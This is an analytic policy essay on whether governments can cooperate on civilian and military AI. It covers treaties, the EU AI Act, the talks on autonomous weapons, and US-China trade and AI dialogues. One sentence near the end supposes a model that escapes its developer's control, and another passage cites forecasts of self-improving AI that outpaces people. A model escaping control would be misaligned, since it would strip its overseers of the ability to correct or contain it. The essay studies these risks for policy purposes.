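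Advanced chips are strategic for at least two of these reasons. Building a competitive chip industry takes many years, and few companies can supply the necessary machines. A trained model is more like a railway, because it has so many uses. But the advantage a model gives a country may not last long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the American model Ergo, from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

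Under Ding and Dafoe's nationalization criterion, a new model scores lower than its importance would suggest if its benefits reach other countries within a few months. The chips and data centres needed to run many copies are harder to obtain than the model, so a government using Ding and Dafoe's criteria could reasonably treat chips as more strategic than any single model.

### Five layers of AI

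The theory's variables have different values across the AI industry. The ratings in this table are judgements, and the loss and detection lag also depend on what an agreement prohibits.

| Layer | Loss from being cheated | Detection lag | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical standards** | Small | Short for compatibility, longer for safety testing | Low, but seldom important | High |
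| **Commercial services** | Usually small | Short for barriers to trade, long for hidden military use | Low | High |
| **Chips and data centres** | Moderate, growing with the amount of computing power | Probably short for large sites, longer for dispersed chips | Low to medium | High |
| **Model weights** | Disputed, possibly severe | Short for public release, potentially very long for secret training or theft | Very low | High |
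| **Weapons and command systems** | Severe | Short for large hardware, long for software | High for many weapons, low for software | High for command software, varied for weapons |

Technical standards are closest to traded goods. If two countries share a format for exchanging data between AI systems, neither gains by secretly abandoning it, as in the earlier example of choosing a common standard. Armies and banks can use the same format without undermining the agreement, because it does not try to separate military from civilian use. Safety-testing standards are somewhat harder to enforce, because a company may save money by skipping a test and saying its system passed, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong.

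Commercial AI services resemble traded goods when governments are negotiating over market access. A developer notices if a foreign government blocks its product, and the developer's own government can retaliate. A promise to use a service only for civilian purposes is much harder to check. The US government's use of Grok became public because of a lawsuit, and a less open government might never have disclosed such use.

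Cheating on limits for chips and data centres usually brings gradual gains. A government that secretly buys 5 per cent more chips than an agreement allows gets a little more computing power, and its rival can respond by buying more. A hidden programme many times that size would be more dangerous, but it would also need more electricity and buildings, which would make it easier to find. This makes large data centres one of the more promising things to limit by agreement, as battleships were in 1922. But inspectors could count the chips without learning what they were computing. To find out, they would need access to the workloads of banks, hospitals and possibly intelligence agencies, which would have strong reasons to refuse.

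Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much harder to control. As Hickey observed, they fit in files small enough to copy and move without being easily detected. If a country publishes weights that it promised to keep private, everyone will know within hours, but nobody can recall the copies. The injured side can only respond to the next release. If a country instead steals weights or trains a prohibited model in secret, the other side may not find out for years. Weights are the layer where AI comes closest to the dead zone.

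Weapons are a more mixed case. Inspectors can count fighter aircraft and measure missiles, whether or not the weapons contain AI, but they cannot see how much autonomy the software has, and the owner could change the software after they leave. Command systems are even harder to inspect because they may have no distinctive hardware.

The war in Iran shows how little outsiders can learn about a command system even after seeing its effects. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but nearly nine months later the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, according to O'Connor. If a treaty had required a person to check every target carefully, other governments would still not know whether anyone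 had broken that rule.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The most uncertain rating in the table is the one for the possible loss from secret progress on models. That loss depends on whether a state with better AI could overpower its rivals before they caught up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI progress to accelerate quickly. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI surpasses the best human programmers early in 2027 and speeds up the research behind later models. By about the end of that year, it is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. If AI systems can improve their successors, a country with a slight lead might use its better AI to widen it.

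The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The same arithmetic shows what a fixed three-month lead would be worth if progress sped up:

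| Time for task length to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The table assumes that the second country keeps improving at the leader's pace, three months behind. If the leader improves faster, its advantage will grow further. But AI that can complete tasks eight times as long does not make an army eight times as strong, and none of these figures measures how easily one state could defeat another.

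So far, the gap between open and closed models has not grown in this way. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

Comparisons of public models can understate a government's lead, however, because developers do not release everything they have. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in 2026 because of its hacking ability, while the US National Security Agency and a few other agencies had access. A rival government that looked only at public models would have missed this.

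Others expect wide adoption to matter more than being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity make countries powerful when they spread throughout the economy. A country with many competent engineers may therefore gain more than the country that made the breakthrough. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023) examined electricity's effects on armed forces and similarly argued that general-purpose technologies have broad military effects, which arrive slowly and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Electricity made warships faster, improved their communications and helped them avoid detection, but navies first had to redesign ships and train crews.

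On this view, a three-month lead in AI models is small compared with the years an army may need to change its equipment, training and procedures. A rival would have time to notice and respond, as it can with an ordinary military build-up. But the comparison with electricity depends on people doing most of the adapting. If AI could redesign equipment and write new procedures itself, adoption might be much faster, although factories would still have to build the equipment.

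The war in Iran gives the diffusion view some support. Strikes hit 13,000 targets within a month, and by July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Despite a large advantage in AI and in nearly everything else, the United States could not force a quick end to the war. But the AI Futures Project's scenario concerns systems far more capable than Maven, so the war cannot refute it.

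This dispute can affect how governments behave before it is settled. In the earlier model, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps an agreement unless cheating gives it at least a roughly 59 per cent chance of disabling its rival. Suppose a secret AI programme would have a 90 per cent chance of disabling the rival if leads are decisive, and no chance if they are not. The government would then cheat only if it thought there was at least about a 66 per cent chance that leads are decisive.

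Fear of being cheated matters at much lower probabilities. Suppose that S, the payoff for cooperating alone, is −20 if leads are decisive and 0 if they are not. A government that thinks decisive leads are 30 per cent likely then faces an average S of −6. The next table shows how confident it must be in its partner before it will cooperate first:

| Probability that leads are decisive | Discovery after one round | Discovery after four rounds |
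|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| **30%** | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| **50%** | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| **100%** | 0.57 | 0.92 |

A government can think that a decisive lead is unlikely and still refuse to limit its AI first, especially if it expects to take a long time to discover cheating. In this example, a government that is certain a lead would be decisive but can detect cheating after one round needs less confidence in its partner than a government that sees only a 30 per cent chance of this but needs four rounds to detect cheating. Faster detection could therefore make agreement easier even if experts never agree on how powerful AI will become.

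## What have governments agreed about civilian AI and about military AI?

Governments have mostly negotiated over civilian and military AI in separate forums, and several of the civilian agreements expressly exclude armed forces. By December 2026 they had written more binding law for civilian AI than for military AI, as Jervis and Lipson would predict. But most of that law is European, and no worldwide treaty specifically on AI was in force for either civilian or military uses.

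### A treaty with one ratification

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Each party must make sure that these activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and decide for itself whether any uses deserve a ban.

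Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks through other measures. Norway promised direct application, the EU said it would rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

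In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories: 15 members of the Council of Europe, plus the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China had not signed. Signing alone does not bind a state to the convention's obligations, and the only ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more, at least three of them from member states. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, and therefore not before 2027.

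The list of signatories fits Gowa's argument about friends and rivals at least as well as Lipson's about issues. In the preamble to the Council of Europe (2024) convention, governments speak of extending their co-operation to states that "share the same values". The convention is therefore good evidence that friendly governments can agree about civilian AI, but poor evidence about whether rivals can.

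Enforcement is light. A party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, so each government describes its own compliance. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, with no panels like those that rule on WTO cases. A breach could go unnoticed for years. But a country that regulates AI while a partner does not loses some business at worst, so S is small and the parties can tolerate poor monitoring.

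The convention excludes national defence. A separate clause lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's founding statute had already put defence outside the organisation's scope in 1949, so the convention's defence exclusion does not reflect a failed attempt to regulate armies. The statute is better evidence for the thesis than the convention is, because eight of the Council's ten founders had joined NATO a month earlier and chose to keep defence out of the body that would write their common rules on other matters.

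### The EU's law and its military exclusion

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is much more demanding. It prohibits a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for AI in areas such as hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. American and Chinese companies must also comply if they sell in the EU.

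The Act does not apply to AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology or maker. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to hospitals and to an army must still meet the Act's rules for the hospital version. If the army later gives its version to the police for ordinary law enforcement, that version falls under the Act too.

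Classifying AI systems by purpose avoids the problem of telling military systems from civilian ones, but only because the Act does not regulate military AI. A treaty limiting military AI could not rely on declared purposes in the same way, because a government that wanted to cheat would declare a civilian purpose.

Governments often keep control of their armed forces even when they trust their partners, so fear of cheating does not explain the exclusion well. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and France and Germany avoid common rules on military AI even though neither expects the other to attack.

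The Act is also an imperfect test of an argument about anarchy, because EU members do not depend on each other's promises in the way that sovereign states usually do. The Commission can fine companies, and the Court of Justice can rule against governments. Members built these powers mainly through decades of economic integration, which indirectly supports the thesis. But the Act's strength shows what an existing authority can do with AI, and few other governments have such an authority.

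### Voluntary principles and the United Nations

Outside Europe, governments have mostly agreed on principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI systems that are transparent, secure and accountable. The 47 adherents include the United States. China is not an adherent, but it endorsed a version of the principles through the G20 group of large economies. The principles carry no penalties, but they have influenced binding law. The Council of Europe and the EU both based their definitions of an AI system on the OECD's.

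In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their models, protect them against theft and publish information about their limits. Since 2025 the OECD has collected reports on how companies follow the code. As with the convention, those subject to the rules write their own reports, but companies may choose not to report.

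The UN General Assembly's agreements on AI involve far more countries. Its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and members adopted without a vote in March 2024, covered only "the non-military domain". In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both also limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks but does not tell governments what to do. Diplomats and others can discuss policy at the Dialogue, but it cannot make rules.

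The United States under Donald Trump opposed even this. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security, but it found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account of their meeting.

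Trump's objection does not seem to be a fear that others would cheat. If his government would rather have no global rules even when everyone else would follow them, the game is Deadlock. This is a problem for the thesis, which predicts that cooperation should be easier on the economic side of AI.

China has been more willing to build institutions, especially ones it could lead. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A year later, at the World AI Conference in the same city, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times (2026) reported. At the conference, Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards. A country that supplies affordable models and helps write the standards can gain customers and influence, so the American government may object to China's relative gains from civilian AI as well as to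 regulation itself.

### Pledges about military AI

Governments have made separate declarations on military AI since 2023. In February of that year, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to use military AI responsibly. The call did not commit any government to giving up a system or admitting inspectors.

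At the same summit the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for compliance with international law, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The first draft's most specific commitment was a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 did not include it.

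The REAIM summits then lost the great powers one at a time:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | 61 | Yes | No |
| **A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom were among those that signed at A Coruña. The text was still non-binding but more concrete than its predecessors. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said this made some governments uncomfortable. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but not to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Strained relations between the United States and Europe probably reduced the number of signatures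 too.

The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain, and a later one arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. General Assembly resolutions on this subject are recommendations, so a government can vote for one without changing its weapons programmes.

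These texts resemble what arms control experts call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation and set no limits on weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recommends such measures because it may be too early for AI arms control. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical quantities, such as the neutrons a warhead emits, and experts from both sides can check the result. But researchers who study the inside of AI models do not yet have methods whose findings every expert would accept as conclusive. A government might therefore be unable to prove that its model was harmless, even if it opened its computers to inspectors.

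### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The only military AI negotiations that might have led to a binding treaty concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. These negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty has five protocols on particular weapons, the most recent from 2003. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

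Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. For the three years to 2026, an expert group had instructions to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group could discuss what an agreement might contain but could not assume that it would be binding. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript (2026).

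The next decision fell to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva that November. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A larger group wanted a binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Worldwide, the campaign counts 130 supporters and only about a dozen opponents, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

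The convention works by consensus, however, so a single government can stop a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as supporters of a treaty tried to keep Russia and the United States on board:

| Time | What the draft told governments to do |
|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could quite explain |
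| **Friday night** | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| **About 2:00 on Saturday** | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| **About 3:30 on Saturday** | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports agree on the result. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported from Geneva that talks will continue for two years and that governments have left open whether anything they produce will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group's old instructions were to discuss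 the elements of an instrument. Governments have now moved to writing one, which is a small advance after more than a decade of talks.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the newspaper's report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text, and some governments argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

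China and Ukraine were both willing to consider a new protocol. China may have risked little by this. Its earlier papers had defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that they would have to be, among other things, impossible to switch off, and few commanders would want such a weapon. Ukraine's willingness is more surprising, because Ukraine depends on drones in its war with Russia and would have much to lose if it obeyed the rules and Russia did not. Perhaps it expected Russia to block the protocol.

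Vaynman and Volpe had suggested that governments regulate conduct where they cannot limit capabilities. Much of the Geneva agenda concerned conduct, above all how much control a person must keep over an attack, and the great powers still opposed it. A rule requiring human control is hard for outsiders to check. It is most tempting to break when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, because a drone that can finish the attack alone then has a large advantage.

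### The agreements compared

The table shows the status of the agreements in late 2026, except that the figure for the American declaration is from late 2024. The Council of Europe's figures are from October 2026.

| | Legal force | Members | Monitoring | Dispute settlement | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIVILIAN** | | | | | |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Binding on parties, but not yet in force | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Parties report on themselves | Negotiation or other peaceful means | US signed but has not ratified; China has not signed |
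| **EU AI Act** | Binding | 27 EU states | National authorities and the European Commission | Courts | Neither, but their companies must comply in the EU |
| **OECD AI Principles** | Non-binding | 47 adherents | OECD reports on national policies | None | US adheres; China endorsed the G20 version |
| **G7 Hiroshima code** | Voluntary | G7 governments and willing companies | Companies report on themselves | None | US takes part; China does not |
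| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue** | No power to make rules | Open to all UN members | None of compliance | None | US voted against the panel's membership |
| **MILITARY** | | | | | |
| **Political Declaration** | Non-binding | 58 endorsers | None | None | US endorsed; China did not |
| **REAIM, A Coruña text** | Non-binding | 35 signatories | None | None | Neither signed |
| **UN resolution of 2024** | Non-binding | 159 votes in favour | None | None | Neither voted against |
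| **Autonomous weapons talks** | No rules yet | 128 parties to the convention | None | None | Both take part |

Governments have adopted new binding rules, and arrangements for monitoring compliance, only for civilian AI. The Geneva Conventions and other laws of war still apply to military AI, because they bind armies whether or not they use AI.

Different voting rules explain some of the gap. The General Assembly could appoint its scientific panel over American opposition because it needed only a majority. The vote was 117 to 2, which would have failed under the consensus rule in Geneva. Consensus among 128 governments is difficult on any subject. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none would object would be about 28 per cent.

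Supporters of a treaty could move to a forum that decides by majority, as some observers now recommend. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s, and produced binding bans that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to be without a weapon that Russia still used. Their reasoning closely matches the argument about S. Majority voting can produce a treaty, but it does not make it any safer for a country to give up a weapon that its rival keeps.

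### Do civilian rules succeed because they ask little?

A sceptic could say that the civilian agreements prove nothing about trade and arms because they require so little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow treaties applies here. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code are voluntary, and parties to the Council of Europe's convention judge their own compliance. Many of the convention's signatories already had human rights law covering much of the same ground.

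The military pledges are shallow too, however, so they can be compared with civilian pledges that require about equally little. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed a non-binding text on military AI at A Coruña. Later that month, at a summit on civilian AI in New Delhi, both endorsed a non-binding declaration along with more than 80 other countries.

This comparison supports the thesis only modestly. The New Delhi text was vaguer than the one from A Coruña, so the great powers may have signed it because it required even less of them. They also do not always sign civilian texts. China signed a declaration at a similar summit in Paris a year before, but the United States refused. Both had supported a vague text on military AI in The Hague in 2023. Governments seem to care how much a text requires of them in both civilian and military AI, and they become wary sooner when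 it concerns their armed forces.

The AI Act is the strongest evidence against the sceptic's view, since it imposes large costs on companies, but it depends on the EU's unusual powers. The United States and China have no civilian AI agreement that is nearly as demanding. The old contrast between GATT's detailed tariff commitments and the meagre record on arms control has not yet appeared in AI among rivals, because they have made few serious commitments on either civilian or military AI.

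### What falls between the two sides

Excluding armed forces makes civilian agreements easier to reach but leaves out many of the highest-stakes uses. Suppose a civilian treaty would prevent 30 per cent of the potential harm from AI, and a treaty that also covered military uses would prevent all of it. If the civilian treaty were certain to pass, negotiators should attempt the wider one only if it had more than a 30 per cent chance of passing. After the Geneva conference, that estimate would be optimistic. The exclusion is therefore defensible if the alternative is no treaty.

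Leaving military AI out of civilian agreements also does more damage because separate military agreements don't cover everything the civilian ones omit. For example, an EU member's army could use software similar to Maven, the system the United States used to choose targets in Iran, without meeting any of the AI Act's requirements. The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without further human intervention, so they would probably not cover software that recommends a target for an officer to approve. The REAIM texts and the American declaration do cover such software, but they aren't binding. If it contributes to a strike on a school, investigators can apply only the general laws of war.

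Some civilian safety work reaches armies indirectly. The EU AI Act requires a developer that sells a powerful general-purpose model in the EU to assess its risks, and an army that buys the same model benefits from that assessment. But the army can then retrain the model for its own purposes, and the Act does not require anyone to assess it again. None of these agreements stops a government from secretly training a powerful model only for its armed forces.

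## How have the United States and China bargained over AI?

Since 2024, leaders and diplomats from the United States and China have held security talks about the dangers of AI, while trade officials have bargained over tariffs, minerals and the chips that AI needs. By December 2026 the trade talks had produced purchase targets and a standing Board of Trade, while the security talks had produced a dialogue, a promised channel for warnings about AI incidents and a few sentences about human control. Rivalry alone cannot explain why the results differ, because the same two governments take part in both. But the trade commitments mostly concern farm products and household goods. The United States sets its own rules on selling AI chips and models to China, and has changed them repeatedly.

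### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. The outcome was modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Chinese delegates also complained at the meeting about American restrictions on China's AI industry, so the security talks included commercial grievances from the start.

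Neither government put arms control officials in charge of its delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that the American delegation was led by an official from the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a technology envoy from the State Department. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

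In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. A government gains little by letting a machine launch its missiles, so it gives up almost nothing by making this promise and has little temptation to break it. That helps explain why the two countries could agree even though no subject is more dangerous and neither side can inspect the other's command system, conditions under which Jervis and Lipson would expect cooperation to be difficult. Although the promise asks little of either government, the United States had dropped a similar one from its declaration on military AI a year before the Lima meeting.

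The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, since generalist diplomats ran the talks and no agency with both technical knowledge and authority had a stake in them. Donald Trump's dislike of AI regulation probably mattered too.

### A truce that rests on threats

In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent, and trade between the two countries came close to collapse. China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work.

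The two governments lowered their tariffs in May, but the dispute revived in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. It would review export applications case by case if the metals were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

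Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the wider controls but kept the April licences, and it promised to buy American soybeans. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed the new blacklist rule, both until 10 November 2026. The United States included the blacklist rule in the same bargain as the soybeans, although the rule is a security measure meant to stop firms with military ties from buying sensitive technology through subsidiaries.

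Each side keeps the truce partly because the other could quickly restore the measures it suspended. Lipson's account of trade depends on prompt retaliation of this kind, but he had smaller losses in mind. A country that loses its supply of rare earths may need years to build new refineries, and its arms makers suffer along with its car makers. American dependence on Chinese rare earths resembles Germany's dependence on imported nitrates before 1914. Although the truce is an economic agreement, a breach could therefore do serious military harm.

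The truce's expiry date also weakens it. Suppose each round of the repeated game is one term of the truce, the governments renew it with probability r, and both go back to defecting if they do not renew it. A government then weighs the next term by δ × r instead of δ. If δ is 0.9 and cooperation requires at least 0.5, the truce holds only if each side thinks renewal is at least 56 per cent likely. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by just two months, to 10 January 2027.

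Compliance has been uneven. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was on course to buy the required 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, as *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports. American officials also complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short. The United States kept to the truce anyway, much as WTO members keep trading while accusing each other of breaking the rules.

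Bessent could be exact about soybeans because the agreement specified a quantity. But the trade talks also produced vague promises about rare earths, the product with the most military importance. The White House mentioned only a goal of returning shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and the two governments could easily disagree about whether China had reached them.

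### The Board of Trade and its "non-sensitive goods"

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The boards have some of the features that Keohane valued in GATT, above all regular meetings where the same officials can follow up on earlier promises. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agricultural working group to hold first meeting soon* (2026). Its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026).

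The Board's main project is a set of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. The cuts would cover around 7 per cent of what the United States bought from China in 2024, but around 21 per cent of what it sold there. The Chinese government listed them in September among the results of Xi's visit to Washington, but they were still a proposal two months later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump and Xi may settle them at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

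The tariff cuts apply to what *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) calls "non-sensitive goods". ABC News gives farm products and holiday decorations as examples. AsiaOne describes the goods as non-strategic, with some farm commodities on the Chinese side and mostly consumer goods on the American side. None of these descriptions includes AI hardware, though the governments could put some ordinary electronics on the final lists. But a lower Chinese tariff would do little for sales of advanced chips, because the main American barrier to those sales is export licensing.

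Starting with easy goods is a reasonable way to build a relationship. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could create more trust. Oye's advice to divide a bargain into small steps supports him. But because the governments chose the goods for being easy, success with them is poor evidence that the Board could handle trade in AI.

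### Why the Treasury handles AI

The new AI talks grew out of the trade talks. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, but as of June, according to Asia Society, the United States had issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump had already put Bessent in charge of those consultations, so Bessent, who has a long-standing interest in AI, took on the AI talks as well.

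Keohane observed that governments can redraw the boundaries of an issue area, but the dangers of AI seem to have become a matter for trade negotiators partly by accident. The negotiators already had a working relationship and access to both presidents, and the State Department's channel had lapsed, so nobody had to decide that these dangers were an economic matter.

The arrangement gives the talks a powerful sponsor but few experts. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Bessent's staff is small. Much of the American government's expertise in testing advanced models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has agreements with the leading developers to test their models but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An executive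 order in June set up voluntary, classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap and finds the same gap in China, where many ministries, regulators and security services share responsibility for AI. None of them has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. As a result, the leaders could endorse cooperation but have nobody able to carry it out. This obstacle has nothing to do with cheating and would delay friendly governments too, although they could more easily lend each other experts.

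Bessent also does not control the most valuable concession the United States could offer, which is better access to chips. The Commerce Department runs export controls, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips before playing down their differences in November. A negotiator with authority over both export controls and AI safety could trade chip access for safety commitments, but Bessent would first have to persuade others in the administration.

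### What the two sides agreed in September

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for AI incidents. Each published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. The American version refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version refers to an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term AI and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement. That term usually means AI far more capable than people, so the American name could wrongly suggest that the talks concern only future systems.

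Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the American government also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text does not use it. A disagreement over a name does little harm, but it shows that the two governments had only loosely agreed on common language.

Some observers compared the incident channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. The public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

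This vagueness makes the channel easy to accept. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and China said nothing, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel, unless it had relied on receiving a warning. S is therefore close to P. But without a threshold for reporting, the United States could not show that China had broken a promise. Each government would also have a reason to stay silent, because even a telephone warning would reveal what its model could do and how poorly it was secured, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

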